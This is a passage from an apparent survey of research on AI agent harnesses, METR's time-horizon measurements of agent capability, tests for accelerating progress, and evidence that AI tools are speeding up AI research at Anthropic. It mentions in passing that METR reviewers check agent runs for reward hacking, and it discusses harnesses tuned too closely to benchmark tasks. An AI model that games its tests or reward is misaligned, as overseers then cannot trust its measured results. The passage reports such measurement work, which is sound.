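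| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points | 1.42 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points | 1.31 | 17% |

The gap nearly halves from the first model to the last, partly because of a ceiling effect. If better tools always rescued a fifth of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, the gap in points would shrink as mini-SWE-agent failed fewer tasks. The share of failures removed drops only from 22% to 17%, so on this measure the ceiling explains most of the change. The odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it) suggest that more of the tools' benefit was absorbed into the model. The tools multiplied the odds by 1.54 on the oldest model and by 1.31 on Opus 4, and a pure ceiling effect would have left that multiplier constant.

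Neither correction is clearly right, and the data are limited. With 500 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain much of the narrowing. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also belong to the same generation, so the data cover only one step between generations. The survey's scores come from different sources, which did not always use the same reasoning settings.

Those settings can matter as much as the harness. The OpenHands harness led mini-SWE-agent by 5.5 points on Sonnet 4 but by only 0.8 on Opus 4.5. mini-SWE-agent's score on Opus 4.5 came from a run with extended thinking. OpenHands would lead by 3.2 points if compared with mini-SWE-agent's score at medium reasoning.

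Together, the SWE-bench figures are compatible with some absorption, but they show a much smaller narrowing than the drop from 20 points to 4.4. Even this narrowing is hard to interpret because models may remember the benchmark's fixes.

*MemoHarness* (2026) searched automatically for better harnesses. The gains were small on programming problems that the model mostly solved already, where there was little room to improve, and larger on long tasks.

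Starace had predicted that harnesses would matter less to more capable models, and tested this on three Claude models of different sizes. On the easier questions, excluding attempts with connection faults, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, it was 26, 22 and 28. It seems that a strong model can do without help on tasks well within its reach but still benefits from it on tasks near its limit, as with the evaluator in Anthropic's three-agent harness. If so, absorption may never finish, because people tend to give stronger models harder work.

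In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) looked for absorption in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Even with the strong GPT-5.6-sol model, a general agent did worse than one with a harness designed for these games. That harness organised the work but did not explain the rules. In one test, having a script restart the game after each loss, which the general agent already knew it had to do, closed 34 to 60% of the gap. The improvements also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

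### Why a gain may not carry over to the next model

A harness improvement can stop working with a new model for several reasons. The new model may no longer have the weakness that the harness corrected. It may have been trained with different tools or a different way of editing files, so an interface that helped the old model makes it perform worse. The improvement may also have suited the test tasks more than the model, in which case it would have failed on other tasks even with the old model.

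*Reinforcement Building* (2026) shows that a harness built for one model can make another perform worse. Its software automatically built harnesses for finding and repairing security flaws. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. General repair procedures carried over between models, but the rest of the benefit depended on how well the harness matched the model.

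The fit also depends on the task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, in more than 50,000 runs. OpenCode came first overall, but the harness rankings changed with both the model and the benchmark.

Other experiments found better transfer between models:

- *HarnessCompass* (2026) improved a harness using GPT-5.4, froze it and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 70.0% to 73.8%.
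- *AutoSaddler* (2026) developed a harness with Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised the weaker Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%.
- In *HarnessNet* (2026), a harness developed on one small model helped two others about as much, including one from a different family.

All of these gains transferred to models of similar or lesser strength. How long a method stays useful depends on whether it still helps a much stronger successor, which none of these experiments tested. Transfer to a weaker model is probably easier, because the weaker model is likely to have the same faults and more. The experiments show that some improvements generalize across models, which is necessary for a method to last but not sufficient.

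Fitting a harness too closely to the test tasks seems to be a common problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used automatic methods to improve a harness on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested it on others. On those other tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. *TransHarness* (2026) cites another test in which a simple harness, after automatic improvement, still did worse than OpenCode with the same model. It also reports its own gains on new tasks, even in mature harnesses, so the problem seems solvable. Still, a large gain on the benchmark used to tune a harness is weak evidence of progress.

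### Training the model and the harness together

If a harness works best with the model it was made for, a company that controls both has an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues argue that harnesses are therefore more likely to concentrate the AI industry than to open it up. Anthropic can train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to Claude's behavior. An outside developer can only adjust its own harness, and with less knowledge of the model. Each new version of Claude might then do better in Claude Code and worse in everyone else's harness.

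Gundlach and colleagues give two further reasons. Harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would increase the return on computing power. Designing harnesses may also come to require a lot of computation, as companies search for better versions and run teams of models. They present all of this as speculation that their data can't establish. The HAL results include exceptionally good scores for Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but those scores don't show how much is due to joint training and how much to a good harness.

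One test of the argument is whether models do best in their own makers' harnesses, and sometimes they do. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, Guo and colleagues found that companies' own set-ups beat the best open-source harness by 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Claude Code, at 58.0%. It reached 76.4% in a harness that *Meta-Harness* (2026) found by automatic search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Google's Gemini CLI, at 59.4%, and highest in TongAgents, an outside harness, at 80.2%. The outside teams may have tuned their harnesses to this benchmark, while Anthropic and Google were building products for everyday use. Even so, outsiders evidently got more out of these models than the makers'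 own tools did, without access to the models' training.

DeepSeek's results also suggest that a lab can avoid tying a model to one harness. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on many kinds of tools and formats and credits this variety for the model's steady performance. On DeepSWE, the model did slightly better in the university-built mini-SWE-agent than in any mode of DeepSeek's own harness. A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to train it this way, because many customers will use it in other software. Joint training could therefore contribute to concentration, but the size of the effect depends largely on how the company chooses to train its model.

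### Can a good harness make a cheap model competitive?

Gundlach and colleagues also consider the opposite outcome, in which good harnesses are cheap to produce and let inexpensive models rival expensive ones. Some evidence supports this. *Reinforcement Building* needed only a few hundred practice runs to fit a harness to a model, which a small company or university could afford. If the right harness can cut costs a hundredfold, even in a few cases, it can matter more than the price difference between two models.

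*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested how much an optimised harness can improve a small model. On LawBench, a set of legal tasks, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model in an optimised harness beat the 120-billion-parameter version in an ordinary one by 16 points when each had a single attempt. When each had 64 attempts and needed only one success, the smaller model was 4 points behind.

The harness made the small model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but the larger model could still solve some tasks that the small one could not. Reliability on the first attempt may be all a customer needs for routine work, but the larger model keeps its advantage on work at the limit of what any agent can do, which is where new records come from. The larger model could also have an optimised harness, so the test somewhat favours the small model.

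The outcome depends partly on how much harnesses can still improve and how fast. Gundlach and colleagues say they do not have enough data over time to answer either question. Most of the other experiments compare harnesses at a single moment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed one harness through many releases but used only one model.

But they have published all 35 versions of Qwen Code with the scripts for testing them. Anyone with enough computing power could run the same versions on each new Qwen model. That would show whether the later versions perform better once a model is strong enough to use them, and how many model generations any lead lasts.

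## Measured trends in what agents can do

Researchers have to give successive models the same test to find out how fast agents improve. METR has done this for models from GPT-2 (2019) to those of late 2026. The resulting measure, called the time horizon, is one of the most quoted figures in arguments about the speed of AI progress.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person suits agents because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, they often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. The calculation goes like this:

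1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks there is no usable measurement, and an expert's value takes its place.
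3. METR chooses a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small practice set and runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
4. A logistic curve, fitted to all the results, gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
5. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

If t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

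ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

A stronger agent has a higher α. The slope β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose an agent has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or a little over two hours. The same curve gives the agent an 86% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing one that takes eight and a half hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 26 minutes. If a later model has the same slope and α = 4.8, its 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, which is one doubling.

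An agent mostly either can do a given task or can't, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 models. Repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

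The human times are also for people new to the project. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR reported that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

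METR revised its tasks in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released from 2023 onward. *AGI Progress Journal* records that the 131-day figure fell to about 123 days after METR tested two more models in February.

In March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measured horizons. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. METR's changelog doesn't include a revised doubling time, so the January and February figures are approximate.

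METR updated its measurements again on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

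A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | From 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days (interval 107–161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| February 2026 | From 2023 | 123 days (interval 100–149) | 7.9 times |
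| November 2026 | Updated tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Over two years, the horizon grows about elevenfold at the seven-month doubling time in the first row and a hundredfold at the 3.6-month doubling time in the last row.

Much of the difference between the estimates in the table comes from which models each one includes. The November figure, about 110 days, lies inside January's interval for models from 2023 onward and is longer than the 89 days for models from 2024 onward. Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 or 2024 than before, but these figures are no evidence that it sped up again during 2026.

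The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. On the old tasks, the doubling time from 2023 onward was 165 days. The revision alone shortened it by about a fifth, for a largely overlapping set of models. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but concedes that it measures a slightly different trend.

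### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is a more careful test of whether progress has sped up, because it uses four measures and checks each candidate curve's predictions against data not used to fit it. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

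Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could break wherever a break fitted the data better. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

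To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its errors on models released over the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process until the end of the series. A curve that merely fits past data tends to do badly in this kind of test.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Doubling the rate of improvement would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.5 months, close to METR's latest figure. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and they imply very different futures. The evidence that growth sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular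 growth curve.

Labs also release models more often now, which can make progress look faster in an analysis that counts each release separately. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between releases and reached the same general conclusions.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have aimed little of their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a modest acceleration could have been missed.

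Epoch AI doesn't claim that reasoning caused the change. Over the same few months, labs expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power for each answer. These are all changes in method, but their separate effects are still unknown.

### Better methods or more computing power

Algorithmic progress is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Researchers usually express it as a reduction in the computing power needed to reach the same result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 600 units of computing power today would take 100 in a year and about 17 in two years.

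Gains in computing power and efficiency multiply. If the computing power behind OpenAI's models had grown as fast as the company's total capacity, about fourfold a year, the combined gain would be 4 × 6 = 24 times a year, and better methods would account for about 56% of it on a logarithmic scale. If the computing power used for each model grew more slowly than total capacity, methods would account for a larger share.

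Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that this happened there. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, people outside the company had tended to assume it used more.

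An outside analyst who overestimates the computing power behind a model will attribute to chips some of the gains that came from methods. Kaplan has records that outsiders lack, but Anthropic is only one company and has not published a full account of where its gains came from.

Kaplan's article also has data on how much of a model's ability comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces figures from the article that compare pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

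| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. If five points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, as they did on the ECI when the index came out, the gain equals about three doublings with no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

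The later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, must account for most of these differences. These differences still take computing power, since reinforcement learning requires a great many practice runs and reasoning models use more computing power for each answer.

The two causes are also hard to separate because labs find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab could owe most of its progress to algorithms that it could not have found with a tenth of the hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes part of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI tools, so the rate of discovery may also be changing.

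### Too few long tasks

METR can measure an agent's limit only if the agent fails often enough, and in early 2026 few of its tasks were still hard enough for the best models to fail. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

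An interval that wide covers more than three and a half doublings. At the time, the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks that take 16 hours to five days.

METR's November update partly addresses this by adding tasks of that kind. But long tasks are expensive to time. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and the rest had estimated lengths. The November additions also rely on estimates, so the new horizons of about a week depend heavily on experts' guesses about how long unfamiliar work would take.

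The evidence of acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any single recent time-horizon estimate, because it doesn't depend only on METR's tasks. Epoch AI also found acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in mathematics.

"You're gonna need a bigger boat" also objects that METR did not test models in Claude Code or Codex, although those harnesses drove much of the practical improvement in 2025. METR can now use both. If METR missed gains from better harnesses in 2025, its trend for that year understates how fast agents improved in everyday use.

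### Errors in the human times

The human time for each task is uncertain, but METR treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, carries the uncertainty through the whole calculation, including uncertainty from the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts that METR leaves out, and the tasks with only estimated times.

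The horizons were less robust than the doubling time, which never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. Only an error factor that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data cannot test this. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

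### Whether every doubling is equal

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount whenever the human time t doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth function that never falls, and estimated its shape from the data.

For most task lengths, f was close to a straight line, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

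On tasks not used to fit the curves, the new version predicted success better than METR's did on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range which includes GPT-4's 4 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimate fell outside METR's margin of error.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's chart after rescaling. But their result changes how the growth should be interpreted, because part of the rise around GPT-4's level took little improvement in ability. Each doubling in the later rise from half an hour to several hours therefore represents more improvement than the chart suggests.

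They also warn that the line may not stay straight beyond the present range of tasks. Horizons could jump with little real improvement if f is flat again between, say, one week and one month, or stall while models keep getting better if f is steep there.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so claims about exponential growth always depend on the choice of scale. That is correct, but a time horizon at least has units that a manager can use. The difference between a one-day task and a one-week task matters to an employer even if the gap in difficulty is unknown.

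The exact formula seems to matter less than the scale. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the agent had the same risk of failing in each minute of work. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. Neither curve explains how a model solves a problem or why it fails.

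### Work that a program cannot grade

A program can check the results of most of METR's tasks, and labs train models by reinforcement learning on that kind of task. Agents should therefore do better on METR's tasks than on most other work.

METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields, but at different levels. If the growth rates were equal, a hundredfold gap would put computer use about two years behind software at growth of ten times a year, and nearly four years behind at 3.3 times a year.

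The gap is larger in data from inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work with horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the projection was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October.

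Naam considers the objection that some requests from employees are impossible. Even a few of these can sharply reduce an 80% horizon. If one request in ten were impossible regardless of length, the 80% horizon of the agent in the earlier example would fall from 26 minutes to about 12, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 128 minutes to 99. If one in five were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon at all. A ratio of 33 at the 80% level could therefore greatly overstate the gap in ordinary usefulness. But impossible requests would not obviously explain slow growth unless they made up close to a fifth of all requests.

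METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives these results in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

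METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier. But grades like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

An agent that can write a week's worth of code may speed up the testing of new agent methods long before it is good at thinking of them. Choosing a research direction takes judgement, and nobody can check the choice automatically for months.

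### Many causes behind one line

A time horizon describes a whole system, including the model, the harness, the tools and the token budget. While the time horizons METR measured were rising, SWE-agent's special editing commands became largely unnecessary, and the ReAct loop stayed in use. The trend would look the same whether labs had replaced every method each year or had kept them all and trained better models.

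Changing the harness alone can change the measured result. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this was noise, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old set-up. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, GPT-4o's drop equals about two months of progress. Differences of this size hardly affect a trend over several years, so one can't tell from the trend whether any one harness improvement lasted.

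The trend is also based on models' public release dates. 机器之心 counts three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If labs keep more of their strongest models to themselves, the public trend will flatten even if research continues as before.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of having many labs. More companies have reached the frontier since 2023, but over the same period computing power has soared and labs have learned to train reasoning models. If more rivals were enough to speed up everything, WeirdML should have accelerated too, because largely the same companies built the models on all four of Epoch AI's measures. Its trend stayed steady, which is weak evidence that, at least for that kind of task, what the labs chose to train for mattered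 more than how many of them there were. A better test would compare skills that many labs are working on with skills that only one or two are, after adjusting for the computing power used on each.

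## Evidence from inside the labs on AI speeding up AI research

One possible reason progress sped up is that AI now helps to build AI, but public tests can't show the cause. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI tools speed up progress in AI. At a factor of two, a lab makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which opened many of its internal records to METR in the autumn of 2026.

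### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training runs, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave the team scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free to analyse the data. The team relied on records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

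Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times instead.

The published evidence is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link those benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

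| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The interval in the first row accounts only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produces most of the spread in the second row, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

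METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also exaggerate the later speed-up.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Adding the most recent internal scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal scores also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the old rate. One could argue this from the public models alone, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A jump may still account for part of the result. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one then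 matched the data quite well.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

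Other causes probably contributed more than AI did to the faster progress in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as the biggest factor. The growth of reinforcement learning may also have contributed. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration across the industry when reasoning models arrived, and AI could do much less of the research then.

In the interviews, one researcher said that staff once skipped some experiments because coding up an idea could take a day or two, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. This should help research on harnesses most, because it needs no training run, whereas an idea about pretraining may still have to wait weeks for chips.

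AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

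Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, and there are some reasons to do so. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But METR depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

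METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August 2026, was worded differently in public and in private. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's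 early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. (Her essay gives the baseline as the previous twelve months, where the other accounts have March 2024 to October 2025.)

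The argument has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Training compute is still growing at the old rate, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates that methods must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
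2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × K), where L is labour and K is experiment compute. With K on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. After several months of it, Cotra guesses that the necessary factor is now about 10.

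A factor of 10 here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking and reading. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

In the first step, if overall progress speeds up by a factor a, and methods previously supplied a share s of it, methods must improve 1 + (a − 1)/s times as fast. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. If labour's weight in research is w instead of one half, the labour factor is the speedup in methods raised to the power 1/w. The table shows how much the answer depends on these numbers.

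| Overall speed-up | Methods' former share of progress | Methods must improve | Labour needed, w = 0.7 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Half | 3 times as fast | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 2 times | Two thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 1.4 times | Half | 1.8 times as fast | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 7.1 times |
| 1.4 times | Two thirds | 1.6 times as fast | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |

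The result depends mostly on the overall speed-up and the weight given to labour. With METR's estimate from all developers (1.4) and equal weights, researchers would need to be about three times as effective, a large gain but far less than a factor of 10. If methods supplied more than two thirds of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Kaplan's remarks suggest they might have, the required factor would be slightly lower still.

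The calculation also assumes that AI helps only by adding labour. An agent that spots early that an experiment will fail, or gets the same answer from a smaller run, also reduces the computing power needed. Anthropic could also have moved chips from other work to experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from the computing power available for experiments. In either case, less labour would have been needed.

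Cotra points out that a factor of 10 matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. The staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Because both numbers are rough, their agreement adds little support to either.

### Eight times as much code

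Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared code base as in 2021–2024. The figure had been 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. This measure at least doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much research speeds up when code output rises eightfold. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, weighted by the share of time each took before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and coding used to take a share β of the time, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes coding took half the time, so research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

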